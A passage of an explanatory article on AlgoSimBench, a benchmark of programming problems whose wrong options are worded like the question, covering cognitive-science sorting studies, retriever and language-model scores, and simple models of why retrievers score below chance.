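# Benchmarks that control surface textual similarity, and why models can score below chance on them

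## Surface similarity, algorithmic similarity and the score that guessing earns

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. In many benchmarks, a system can often pick the right answer from the wording alone, without the reasoning that the designers wanted to measure. Some designers control for this by pairing a problem with one option that needs the same method but is worded quite differently, and adding wrong options that are worded much like the problem but need other methods. A system that chooses by similar wording then scores worse than it would by guessing at random.

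Competitive programming problems are good material for such tests. Each is a short story containing a computational task, and contestants write a program that performs the task within a time limit. *AlgoSimBench* (Li and Mooney, 2025) is a benchmark of 402 multiple-choice questions about such problems. In the paper's illustrative problem, each of $n$ friends lives in a house at a whole-number coordinate on a number line and may move one step left or right, or stay put. The task is to find the smallest and largest numbers of houses that can end up occupied.

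A sweep from left to right solves the problem. To find the smallest number, it starts with the leftmost friend, at coordinate $x$, and gathers everyone who lives at $x$, $x+1$ or $x+2$ in the house at $x+1$, then repeats with the next friend who is left over. To find the largest number, it gives each friend, in the same order, the leftmost free house within reach. Both procedures are greedy algorithms, which take the best available step each time and never go back. The hard part is proving that no other arrangement could do better.

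In another problem, set in Bytecity, $n$ friends stand on a straight road, with friend $i$ at point $x_i$ and able to move at any speed up to $v_i$. The task is to find the least time in which they can all meet at one point. The story is nearly the same, but the greedy sweep is no help, and the solution is instead a binary search on the time $t$. Within time $t$, friend $i$ can reach any point from $x_i - v_i t$ to $x_i + v_i t$, so everyone can meet exactly when all these intervals share a point. If they do, the search tries a shorter time, and if they don't, a longer one, halving the range at each step.

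In a third problem, cats each have a ribbon of colours, and the beauty of a ribbon is the number of times its most frequent stretch of colours appears. Each cat recolours one position per turn for $n$ turns, and the task is to find whose ribbon ends up the most beautiful. A long stretch can never appear more often than its first colour, so only single colours matter, and each cat should (except in one corner case) keep recolouring positions to the most common colour on its ribbon. The story does not involve a road or moving house, but the problem has the same two expert labels as the number-line problem, "greedy stays ahead" and "structural arguments".

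The number-line and Bytecity problems have high surface similarity, which means that their wording, story, names and format are alike. The number-line and ribbon problems have algorithmic similarity, which means that solving them takes similar methods, regardless of their wording. Li and Mooney build a multiple-choice question from these texts. The number-line problem is the reference problem, which a system must match to one of the options. The ribbon problem is the target, or correct option. The Bytecity problem is a distractor, a wrong option meant to attract a system that uses the wrong feature.

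A cue is any feature of a question that a system can use to choose an answer. The word "friends" is a cue, and so is the algorithm that solves the problem, if the system can work it out. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in some body of data but isn't what the test is supposed to measure. Wording is usually a decent shortcut, since two problems about the quickest route between towns will probably both mention roads and both call for a shortest-path algorithm. Li and Mooney deliberately inverted that correlation, so wording in their questions is a reversed cue, which is a cue designed to point to wrong answers.

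### How a program scores the likeness of two texts

BM25 is a search formula from the 1990s that works on word counts. It takes a query (here, the reference problem) and a document (one of the options) and adds up a contribution from each word $t$ in the query:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{f_t\,(k+1)}{f_t + k\,(1 - b + b\,L/\bar{L})}$$

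The logarithm measures how rare the word is, where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. The fraction measures how much the document uses the word, where $f_t$ is the word's count in the document, $L$ is the document's length and $\bar{L}$ is the average document length. The constants $k$ and $b$ are commonly about 1.2 and 0.75.

In a collection of 1,000 problems where 50 mention "friends" and all contain "the", the rarity weight of "friends" is about 3 and that of "the" is about 0.0005. In a document of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its weight by 1, two occurrences by about 1.4 and ten by just under 2, so each repetition adds less. When the number-line problem is the query, the Bytecity text scores about 3 points for "friends" and some more for "line". The methods add nothing to the score because neither story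 contains the terms "greedy" or "binary search".

Embeddings are less literal. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers or more. To compare two texts, a program takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Cosine similarity is easy to calculate by hand when each text is represented by two numbers. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in almost the same direction, and their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles, and their similarity is 0. A retriever is a system that calculates the similarity between a query and each candidate text, then ranks the candidates from highest to lowest.

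The meaning of the angle depends on how the network was trained. Developers usually train these networks on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, so that the embeddings in each pair point in similar directions. As a result, an embedding can match "road" with "street", where BM25 finds no overlap. But this mostly extends the comparison from words to subject matter, so a story about friends on a line still tends to match other stories about friends on a line. A reader has to work out that binary search solves the Bytecity problem, and ordinary training pairs do little to teach the network to make that kind of inference. Developers could instead train on pairs that share a method, so this is a tendency of common embedding models, not a limit on what a vector can represent.

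The equation $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ has the same content as $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} = 1$ and as the statement that a two-dimensional vector has length one. All three describe a circle, while $x + y = 1$ describes a straight line. Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026) use this example in *MathNet*, a large collection of olympiad mathematics problems with a retrieval test. They say current retrievers often rank $x + y = 1$ as closer to $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ than the equivalent formulations are, because the two strings share so many characters.

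### The guessing rate

A test's chance level is the expected score from choosing answers uniformly at random, so it depends on the number of options and the scoring rule. With four options and one right answer per question, the chance level is 25%, or about 100 right answers on 402 questions. Always answering "C" scores about the same if the designers have shuffled the options.

Luck typically moves a guesser's score by a couple of percentage points on a test of this length, so a score of 24% would be consistent with guessing. But BM25, working from the problem statements, scored 12.7% on AlgoSimBench, which is about 51 of 402 questions and about half the score expected from guessing. A system with no information about the answers would almost never score that low, so BM25's choices must be negatively correlated with the right answers. In the extreme case, if the option that shares the most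 words with the reference problem were always a distractor, a program that always picked that option would score zero.

### Novices, experts and what they sort by

Psychologists distinguished surface from method long before anyone applied the distinction to language models. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 mechanics problems on index cards to eight advanced physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The problems came from a standard textbook, three from each of eight chapters. Both groups were told to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper.

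The experts and novices made similar numbers of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, and both groups closely reproduced their piles when they sorted again, but the contents of the piles differed. All eight novices put together two problems about rotating disks, and seven of the eight put together two about blocks on an inclined plane. Six of the eight experts paired two problems that looked nothing alike but can both be solved with conservation of energy. Chi and colleagues used "surface structure" for the objects, physics terms and physical layout that a problem mentions, and "deep structure" for the physics law that solves it. The experts also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the novices, which fits the idea that they had to do some of the solving before they could sort.

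When problems are selected from a textbook, it is not entirely clear what people are responding to, so Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems that crossed surface features with laws. Springs, for example, appeared under more than one law, and one pair of problems differed only in the final question. A novice who had taken one mechanics course sorted entirely by surface features, while a professor's piles matched the intended laws for every problem but one. A fourth-year physics student sorted by principle but then split the force problems according to the objects in them. Two of the new problems were designed to mislead. Their stories mentioned energy, but the main principle behind their solution was conservation of momentum, and the novice put them under "Conservation of Energy". These problems in effect used a reversed cue, some four decades before AlgoSimBench.

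The samples were small, and the account of the 20-problem study describes individual sorters. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) calls the sorting experiment notoriously difficult to replicate. One likely reason is the choice of cards. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (2012) reports that a later researcher, Veldhuis, tried several sets and could tell experts from novices by their use of surface features only with sets that had the surface and conceptual features built in, such as a grid of four surface features by four conceptual features. I think this weakens the claim about how students sort everyday homework but supports the test design.

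 When wording and method go together, as they mostly do in a textbook, a sorter can follow either and produce the same piles.

The same caution applies to a recent result with a language model. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* reports a test in which GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, sorted 60 of the author's own exam questions under the original sorting instruction. The model grouped them by topic and solution, and none of its groups were of the "car problem" type. But the exams were not designed to separate wording from method, so the result is weak evidence of which one the model used.

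Surface features affect experts too. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people to decide whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions, a task close to AlgoSimBench's. Experts relied mainly on deep structure, but surface similarity still clearly hurt their performance. When Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that affected a problem's difficulty, the two groups circled largely the same words. The experts differed in drawing further inferences from them, for example from "neglecting friction" to "no external forces", and from there to a conservation law.

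The classic study in programming is by Weiser and Shertz (1983). According to *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), six novices (undergraduates), nine experts (graduate students) and four managers classified 27 programming problems. Novices tended to sort by application area and experts by the algorithm they would use, while the managers differed from both. *Making sense of card sorting data* (Fincher and Tenenberg, 2005) adds that participants could make as many categories and take as much time as they liked, and that the novices were faster and disagreed more among themselves. With groups this small, the finding is suggestive at best, but it matches the pattern in physics, and AlgoSimBench applies the same criterion as the experts.

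Sorting cards is easier in one respect than much real problem solving, because all the problems are in view, whereas people often have to remember a useful precedent first. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, set out to separate what brings a stored case to mind from what makes people judge a match to be sound. They expected judgements of soundness to depend on shared relations. Gentner (1987), in *Mechanisms of Analogical Learning*, had already argued that surface similarity matters more for retrieving a case from memory than for drawing inferences once an analogy is in view. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, cite the 1993 study as evidence that people sometimes transfer relations spontaneously, but conclude that most remindings appear to follow surface similarities such as characters and settings.

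Relying on surface similarity in recall is often harmless. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) point out that many remindings are mundane, as when one bicycle reminds someone of another, and in those cases surface and structure agree. Still, the difference between recalling and judging matters for machines too. Searching an archive is a recall task, while choosing among four options in a language model's prompt is a judging task, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

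### When "the same method" is unclear

So far each problem has come with one method, but a problem can have several. In *The Novice Programmers' Syndrome of Design-by-Keyword*, Ginat (2003) set 31 high-school students this task: given the sizes of $N$ boxes, say whether one box is at least twice the size of another. Eleven students compared every pair. Fourteen found the smallest and largest boxes in one pass and compared only those two, which is enough because if any pair qualifies, that one does. Six found the smallest box and compared it with all the others.

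Strictly, algorithmic similarity is a relation between solutions, so it applies to problems only once someone has chosen a solution for each. A student who solves Ginat's box problem by comparing all pairs would match it with any task that needs an exhaustive search through pairs, while one who looks at the extremes would match it with something like finding the widest gap between two temperatures in a list. Ginat asked for the most efficient program, which rules out comparing all pairs, since a million boxes would take about 500 billion comparisons. Other problems have several good solutions, so a benchmark designer needs a convention for deciding which problems count as similar. Li and Mooney rely on labels from human experts.

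Comparing solutions instead of problem statements does not automatically remove surface effects, because a problem's wording can influence which method people choose. In Ginat's interviews, many of the students who compared all pairs said that the phrase "whether there is a pair of boxes" had suggested that method.

Even with the solutions fixed, sameness comes in degrees. Wen and colleagues distinguish three in mathematics:

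- Invariance is strict equivalence: two problems differ only in how they present the same structure. Finding $f$ such that $f(x^2 - y^2) = (x - y)(f(x) + f(y))$ is the same task as finding $g$ such that $(g(a) + g(b))(a - b) = g(a^2 - b^2)$.
- Resonance is partial: the problems are different, but the same idea, lemma or proof strategy helps with both.
- Affinity is relatedness of theme, such as two problems about prime numbers, with no need for a common method.

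The categories are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Wen and colleagues list $4^x + 6^x = 9^x$ and $(2/3)^x + (3/2)^x = 5/2$ as an invariant pair. Dividing the first equation by $6^x$ and writing $u$ for $(3/2)^x$ gives $1/u + 1 = u$, so $u$ is about 1.618. The same substitution turns the second equation into $1/u + u = 5/2$, so $u$ is 2 or 1/2. The equations share a substitution but have different solutions, which makes them a case of resonance. Conversely, the pair that Wen and colleagues give as an example of mere affinity may be more closely related than that label implies. It consists of a statement about the largest prime factor of the binomial coefficient $\binom{2n}{n}$ and the theorem that a prime always lies between $n$ and $2n$. Paul Erdős's proof of that theorem works by studying the prime factors of $\binom{2n}{n}$.

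On this scale, AlgoSimBench's targets can only be chosen for resonance, because a shared label means that two problems share a technique, not that they are equivalent. The number-line and ribbon problems are towards the weak end of resonance. They share a style of argument, but a competent programmer could solve both without noticing the similarity.

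## How AlgoSimBench selects its answers and distractors, and how models score

Two problems with the same label are more likely to share a method when the label is narrow. Most tags on Codeforces, a popular contest site, are broad. The 15 most common account for about 90% of tag uses, and one of them, "dynamic programming", covers any method that builds an answer from stored answers to smaller versions of the problem. Li and Mooney wanted labels that name a specific technique, such as "longest increasing subsequence" or "0/1 knapsack".

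Li and Mooney took these labels from four community sites where competitors study: The Ultimate Topic List, CP Algorithms, ProgVar and USACO Guide. The problems come from the contest sites Codeforces, AtCoder and CodeChef, and each has a verified solution written by a human. They started with 1,522 problems, merged the sites' labels by hand and dropped problems whose labels were too broad, ambiguous or duplicated. That left 1,317 problems, about 85% of them from Codeforces.

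The 25 most common new labels cover only about 40% of the data, so most labels apply to few problems. Problems have 1.11 labels on average, so at least 89% have just one. The number-line and ribbon problems are unusual in having two each.

### Choosing the options

For each reference problem $p$, with its set of labels $Y_p$, Li and Mooney chose the options as follows:

1. Candidates for the target $q$ must have exactly the same labels as the reference problem, so $Y_q = Y_p$.
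2. Candidates for the distractors $d_1, d_2, d_3$ must have no label in common with it. Their labels must also come from different subcategories and be worded differently, which should exclude pairs like "knapsack DP" and "digit DP" (DP is short for dynamic programming).
3. Li and Mooney removed edge cases by hand.
4. An embedding model scored how similar each remaining candidate's statement was to the reference problem's. The target is the candidate with the lowest score, and the distractors are the ones with the highest, subject to $\text{Sim}(p, d_i) > \text{Sim}(p, q)$ for every distractor.
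5. A random shuffle put the four options in order.

Suppose three other problems have the same label as the reference problem, and their similarities to it are 0.62, 0.71 and 0.80. The least similar, at 0.62, becomes the target. The distractors are the three most similar problems with unrelated labels, which might score 0.91, 0.90 and 0.88.

The target comes from a much smaller pool than the distractors. The finished benchmark uses 903 problems and 231 labels, or roughly four problems per label, one of which is the reference problem. So the target is typically the least similar of a handful of candidates, while the distractors are the most similar of perhaps a thousand. The distractors should therefore look very much like the reference problem, but the target may be only moderately different from it.

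Some of the 1,317 problems aren't in any question because they had no partner with the same labels, had no suitable distractors or failed a similarity threshold. Li and Mooney also left out some problems with very common labels, such as binary search, for variety. The 402 questions have 2,010 places for problems (one reference problem and four options each), so each problem used appears more than twice on average. A retriever that represents one problem poorly may therefore get several questions wrong, which makes the scores a little less certain than if the 402 questions were independent.

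Shuffling the options matters because language models often favor certain positions. When Li and Mooney kept the right answer in the same position for every question, testing A, B, C and D in turn, models tended to choose later options. Shuffling doesn't remove this bias, but it stops the bias from raising or lowering the expected score. Scores varied little across four different shuffles, from 40.3% to 42.5% for GPT-4o and from 33.5% to 36.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

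### A full question

One question in the paper has a reference problem about a character called Orac, who has a sequence of $n$ whole numbers. Orac takes the least common multiple (LCM) of every pair and wants the greatest common divisor (GCD) of the results. The four options are:

- A: Friends at a party pass biscuits to each other at random. Find the expected time until one person has them all.
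- B: Given a whole number $N$, repeatedly divide it by a prime power that divides it exactly, never using the same prime power twice. Find the largest possible number of divisions.
- C: Join necklace parts into a single necklace so that the pearls at each join have colour numbers that match in as many final binary digits as possible.
- D: The "MEX" of an array is the smallest positive whole number missing from it. Find the MEX of the MEXes of all the stretches of an array.

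Li and Mooney print the question without marking the answer, but the mathematics suggests it is B. The reference problem can be solved by factoring every number into primes and treating each prime separately. For a given prime, the exponent in the LCM of two numbers is the larger of their two exponents. The exponent in the GCD of all the LCMs is the smallest of these larger values. It comes from the pair with the two lowest exponents, so it equals the second-lowest exponent in the sequence. With 4, 6 and 8, the exponents of 2 are 2, 1 and 3, so the second-lowest is 2. The exponents of 3 are 0, 1 and 0, so the second-lowest is 0. The GCD is therefore $2^2 = 4$, which matches the direct calculation from the LCMs 12, 8 and 24.

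Option B is also solved by treating each prime's exponent separately. For a prime with exponent $e$, the best plan is to divide by its first power, then its second, then its third, and so on, as long as the exponents used add up to no more than $e$. For example, $N = 24 = 2^3 \times 3$ allows three divisions, by 2, 4 and 3.

The other options need different methods. A requires reasoning about expected values. C is a graph problem in which each necklace part links two colours and the task is to find a closed route that uses every link once. A standard solution to D uses a segment tree, a data structure for looking up information about ranges quickly, to track where each number last appeared.

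D reads most like the reference problem. Both begin by defining a function with a three-letter name, give a named character a sequence $a$ of length $n$, and apply one function to many parts of the sequence and then another to the results. B has no character or sequence, but like the reference problem, it involves positive integers and their divisors. An embedding that captured this shared subject could get the question right even if it captured nothing about how to solve either problem, so choosing the least similar candidate under one embedding does not remove every helpful surface cue.

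### Retrievers score below chance

Li and Mooney had each retriever rank the four options, using the reference problem's statement as the query. A retriever gets the question right if it ranks the target first. The results in the table come from the current version of the paper, except those for BERT and TF-IDF, which come from the first version (July 2025). TF-IDF is related to BM25 and, like it, gives rare words more weight. The other eight retrievers are neural networks.

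| Retriever | Main training material | Parameters (millions) | Right out of 402 | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | general text | 110 | 21 | 5.2% |
| GraphCodeBERT | code and its comments | 125 | 27 | 6.7% |
| CodeBERT | code and its comments | 125 | 28 | 7.0% |
| CodeRankEmbed | code search | 137 | 31 | 7.7% |
| TF-IDF | none | – | 38 | 9.5% |
| Jina-Code-V2 | code search | 161 | 42 | 10.4% |
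| BM25 | none | – | 51 | 12.7% |
| BART | general text | 139 | 53 | 13.2% |
| CodeSage-v2 | code | 356 | 61 | 15.2% |
| SFR-Embedding-Code | code search | 400 | 87 | 21.6% |

All ten are below the chance level of 25%, though the evidence is much weaker for SFR than for the rest. SFR got 87 right, and about one random guesser in 15 would get that many or fewer, so its result is compatible with guessing. CodeSage got 61 right, and a guesser would get that many or fewer less than once in 100,000 attempts.

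Training on code isn't enough to prevent low scores. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT did worse than BM25, which has no training. Among the neural networks, scores rise almost in step with size, but the larger models were also trained differently, so it's hard to say which helped. All eight retrievers in the current version scored above 30% when they compared correct solutions instead of problem statements, so the low scores depend on the input.

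BM25's score on AlgoSimBench is far below chance, but a nearly identical score is far above chance in the test used by *Beyond the Surface* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For that test, the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote five new versions of each programming problem, with a different story but the same solution. In one example, a shopper choosing the most expensive affordable gift becomes an engineer choosing the strongest safe crystal for a spaceship. The retrievers then searched a whole collection for these versions. BM25 ranked one of them first for 13.1% of problems and CodeBERT for 9.6%. These are poor results for a search engine, but a random pick from a large collection would almost never be right.

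Zhang and colleagues also trained a retriever, SolveRank, on pairs of problems with the same solution but different wording. It ranked a matching version first 68.2% of the time, which supports the view that an embedding can represent a problem's solution method if it is trained to. However, DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the training pairs and the versions in this test, so SolveRank may have partly learned to recognise how that model rewrites a problem. It's not clear how well it would do on pairs of problems that different people wrote independently, as in AlgoSimBench.

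### The BART puzzle

BART got 53 questions right, which is odd for a different reason. The selection rule requires every distractor to be more similar to the reference problem than the target is, so the embedding model used for selection should always rank the target last and score exactly 0%. Li and Mooney cite the BART paper for that model.

Li and Mooney don't explain this in either version of the paper. In the appendix, they identify the BART in the retrieval test as "bart-base", the smaller of the two standard sizes, but they don't specify which BART they used for selection. In the first version, they describe the selecting model only as a "dense similarity model" with "predefined thresholds". Their dataset's documentation doesn't help either, since it lists problem IDs and labels for each question but no similarity scores.

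There are several possible explanations:

- The selection may have used a different model, such as the larger BART or a version with further training.
- BART produces a vector for each word or word fragment, and a program has to combine these into one vector for the whole text. It can average them or take just one, and the choice can change which texts come out as similar.
- The two steps may have used different texts, for example with and without the sample inputs and outputs.
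- Li and Mooney may have replaced some options by hand after the embedding model had chosen them. In the paper's description the manual check comes before the similarity ranking, and in that order it could not break the rule.

If bart-base had been very close to the selecting model, it should have scored among the lowest of the ten retrievers, but it has the third-highest score. BERT, at 5.2%, behaves much more like the selecting model. This makes a few manual replacements an unlikely explanation, since they would have to affect at least 53 questions. A difference in the model or in how it combined its vectors seems more plausible.

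The released IDs identify the five problems in each question, so anyone with the problem statements could score them with several versions of BART and see whether one gets every question wrong. Until someone does, the inequality in the selection rule is best read as applying to one unidentified scorer. The low scores don't depend on the result, because nine other retrievers show the same pattern.

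### Language models that read all the options

Li and Mooney tested the language models in a harder but more informative setup than the retrievers. They gave each model the reference problem, all four options and a definition of algorithmic similarity in a single prompt, and encouraged it to reason before choosing a letter. For six of the models, they also report how often the model's first program for a problem was correct.

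| Language model | Right target | First program correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.8% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% | 16.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.5% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 52.1% |
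| o3-mini | 65.9% | – |

The retrievers score below chance, while ten of the twelve language models score clearly above the 25% expected from guessing and the other two score about 25%. None of the language models scores close to BM25's 12.7%, which is roughly what a language model would get by always choosing the option with the most similar words.

The two scores near 25% are hard to interpret because a model could get such a score either by ignoring the reversed cue or by following it part of the time. Llama-3.1-8B may have been choosing more or less at random. But a model would also score 24% if it followed the wording on 60% of the questions and got a tenth of those right, while getting 45% of the others right.

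The two highest-scoring models are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 generated about 8,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, compared with about 500 for DeepSeek-V3, and scored 8.5 points higher. But o3-mini did slightly better than R1 with about 2,100 tokens, so output length alone doesn't explain the scores.

### Which questions go wrong

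Even o3-mini chose a distractor in 137 of the 402 questions. Harder problems don't seem to account for the models' errors. Li and Mooney found a correlation of −0.15 between a problem's Codeforces difficulty rating, which is roughly the skill rating of a competitor with an even chance of solving it, and the probability that a language model would get it wrong. The models made slightly fewer errors on harder problems, but the p-value was 0.45, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would occur 45% of the time by chance if difficulty and errors were unrelated. Li and Mooney attribute the lack of a clear relationship to the difference between recognizing that a problem needs a segment tree and writing a correct one.

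The reported correlation of −0.15 between difficulty and error rate has a p-value of 0.45, which fits a calculation with only about 27 data points. Over all 402 questions, the p-value would be about 0.003. Codeforces ratings run from 800 to 3,500 in steps of 100, which makes 28 levels, so Li and Mooney probably calculated an error rate for each level and correlated those rates with the ratings. With 27 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.24. This makes it unlikely that models fail much more often on harder problems, but a modest effect in either direction is possible.

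Li and Mooney go further and call solving problems and identifying their algorithms "two fairly independent axes". The table above suggests that the two are related across models, with a correlation of about 0.85 between solving and matching for the six models that have both figures. The sample is small, and general ability probably drives both scores. The two findings are still compatible, because a difficult problem may be no harder to match than an easy one, even if models that solve more problems also tend to match more of them.

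The algorithm seems to matter more than the difficulty. Li and Mooney compared how often each label occurred in the questions that models got wrong with how often it occurred overall. The labels with the largest excess among the errors included:

- interval dynamic programming, which solves short stretches of a sequence and combines them into longer ones
- the fast Fourier transform, which can multiply long polynomials quickly
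- minimum-cost flow and bipartite matching, which assign things to each other under constraints
- constructive problems, which ask for any object with certain properties and have no single standard method
- minimum spanning trees, the cheapest way to connect a network

Labels that were less common among the errors included Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, breadth-first search, divisibility and several techniques for trees (branching networks without loops), such as lowest common ancestors and centroid decomposition. Models had little trouble identifying centroid decomposition, despite its reputation for difficulty.

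Li and Mooney suggest that methods like dynamic programming and the fast Fourier transform are hard to identify because they apply in very different circumstances. The other list fits this idea. A problem that needs centroid decomposition almost always has to mention a tree, and a shortest-path problem usually has to mention distances or costs between places, but a counting problem may involve a polynomial multiplication that isn't apparent from the story. If this is right, part of the models' success comes from features of the problem statement that correlate with the method, even in a test whose wording is meant to mislead. Minimum spanning trees fit less well, because those problems also tend to mention a network.

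The label data can't support much more than that. Each of these labels covers at most about 2% of the problems, so a few questions could move a label from one list to the other.

### Newer models

All twelve language models date from 2024 or 2025. Li and Mooney's June 2026 revision, for the IJCAI conference, added five of them to the original seven, and nobody appears to have published AlgoSimBench results for newer models since.

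Models have become much better at programming since then. On November 19, 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were tied at 100% on Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard that uses problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Solving and matching were closely related in the older models, so current models would probably score well above 66% on AlgoSimBench. They may also remember some of the labels, which have been on public websites for years. They might still not reach 100%, since a model can solve both problems correctly and prefer a method other than the labeled one.

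The retrievers are dated too. *Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test of newer ones. Its benchmark, CoREB, uses rewritten contest problems. In one task, the retriever is given a program and has to find the problem it solves among 875 descriptions. Of these, 175 are real, and a language model wrote the other 700, four plausible but wrong descriptions for each real one. The score, nDCG@10, is 1 if the right description always comes first and falls as wrong ones rank above it. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 scored 0.81, and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding scored between 0.62 and 0.73.

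These are good results, but the method is explicit in a program, while a reader has to infer it from a problem statement. CoREB therefore can't show whether the same models would still score below chance when comparing two problem statements. It does cast doubt on the idea that larger retrievers would solve the problem. Xue and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one on this task, and worse than even the 0.6-billion-parameter one at matching programs across programming languages.

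## Why following a reversed cue scores below chance

Two simple models explain why the retrievers scored below chance but above zero on AlgoSimBench. A mixture model assumes that on each question the system finds the method, follows the wording or guesses. A scoring model gives each option a score that combines wording, method and noise.

### The mixture model

Suppose a system finds the right method on a share $r$ of the questions and picks the target. On a share $c$ it follows the wording and picks a distractor. On the rest it guesses, and it is right a quarter of the time. Its accuracy is

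$$A = r + \frac{1 - r - c}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A - \frac{1}{4} = \frac{3r - c}{4}.$$

The system scores below chance whenever $c$ is more than three times $r$. Guessing scores an average of a quarter of a point per question. Finding the method scores three quarters of a point more than guessing, and following the wording scores a quarter of a point less, so following the wording on three questions cancels the gain from finding the method on one.

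If neither retriever ever finds the method ($r = 0$), BM25's score of 12.7% implies a $c$ of about 0.49, and BERT's 5.2% implies about 0.79. These are the smallest values of $c$ that fit, because a retriever that gets some questions right through the method must follow the wording on more of the others to end up with the same score. The table gives the full range of $r$ and $c$ for several AlgoSimBench scores.

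| System | Score | Finds the method ($r$) | Follows the wording ($c$) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 5.2% | 0–5% | 79–95% |
| BM25 | 12.7% | 0–13% | 49–87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9% | 0–24% | 4–76% |
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 22–42% | 0–59% |
| o3-mini | 65.9% | 55–66% | 0–34% |

Scores near 25% are the least informative about $c$, because a system scores exactly 25% whenever $c = 3r$. For example, a system that finds the method on 20% of the questions and follows the wording on 60% gets the same score as one that guesses on every question. Only an experiment that changes the cues can distinguish the two.

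With $k$ options instead of four, the break-even point is $c = (k-1)r$. Accuracy can fall 50 points below chance on a test with two options but only 10 points on a test with ten, so reliance on a reversed cue is easier to detect when there are few options.

BM25 compares words on every question and never guesses, so the mixture model doesn't describe it literally. In one sense its $c$ is 1, and the target happens to share the most words with the reference problem 12.7% of the time. This can happen because a different model chose the distractors. The estimate of 0.49 is better understood as the net effect of wording than as the fraction of questions on which BM25 relies on wording. A model in which the strength of this effect varies is closer to how retrievers work.

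### The scoring model

In the scoring model, option $i$ gets the score

$$S_i = w_s s_i + w_m m_i + e_i,$$

where $s_i$ is how well its wording matches the reference problem, $m_i$ is how well its method matches, and $w_s$ and $w_m$ are the weights that the system gives to each. The last term, $e_i$, is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent for each option. A retriever that always gives the same output still has noise in this sense, because irrelevant features such as a text's length affect its scores.

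The system picks the option with the highest score. If the three distractors (subscript $d$) match the reference problem equally well, only one number matters, the net advantage of the target (subscript $t$) measured in noise standard deviations:

$$\delta = \frac{w_m(m_t - m_d) - w_s(s_d - s_t)}{\sigma}$$

The first term in the numerator is the weighted method gap, which favours the target, and the second is the weighted surface gap, which favours the distractors. The probability that the target wins is

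$$P(\delta) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x - \delta)\,\Phi(x)^3\,dx.$$

Here $\varphi(x-\delta)$ is the probability density of the target scoring $x$, and $\Phi(x)^3$ is the probability that all three distractors score less than $x$. Green and Dai (1991) evaluated this integral in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals* for perception experiments in which a person picks the one alternative that contains a signal. They needed only $\delta \ge 0$ because a signal raises the average score of its alternative, but a reversed cue makes $\delta$ negative.

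When $\delta = 0$, the four options are interchangeable and the system picks the target 25% of the time. That probability rises with $\delta$, so the system scores below chance exactly when $\delta < 0$, which means the weighted surface gap is larger than the weighted method gap.

A retriever can be sensitive to the method and still score far below chance. Suppose each distractor has a surface match of 0.9 and a method match of 0, while the target has a surface match of 0.6 and a method match of 1. If the retriever gives surface match a weight of 10 and method match a weight of 2, each distractor scores 9 and the target scores 8. With noise of standard deviation 1 added to each score, the target ranks first 6.8% of the time. Raising the method weight to 3 ties the scores before noise and brings accuracy to 25%, which is chance. Raising it to 4 brings accuracy to 55%.

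BM25's score corresponds to a deficit of about 0.57 standard deviations and BERT's to about 1.17. These deficits are fairly modest, but even a small one lowers accuracy considerably when the target must outscore three distractors.

Noise raises the score of a system that is below chance. In the example with a method weight of 2, doubling the noise halves the deficit and raises the score from 6.8% to 14%. A system that reads the wording less reliably is harder to mislead, and one that can't read the text at all guesses. *ADAGE* (2026), which tests analogical reasoning in several languages, reports a pattern consistent with this. On the Arabic questions, 34.4% of the models' errors were near matches and 26.9% were options from random clusters. On the Amharic questions, where the models were close to chance, their errors were split almost equally among the three types of distractor.

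### Why selection makes the surface gap large

Two problems picked at random would differ in surface match by chance, and the difference would sometimes favour the target. AlgoSimBench's surface gap is large because Li and Mooney picked the distractors from the top of a long ranking.

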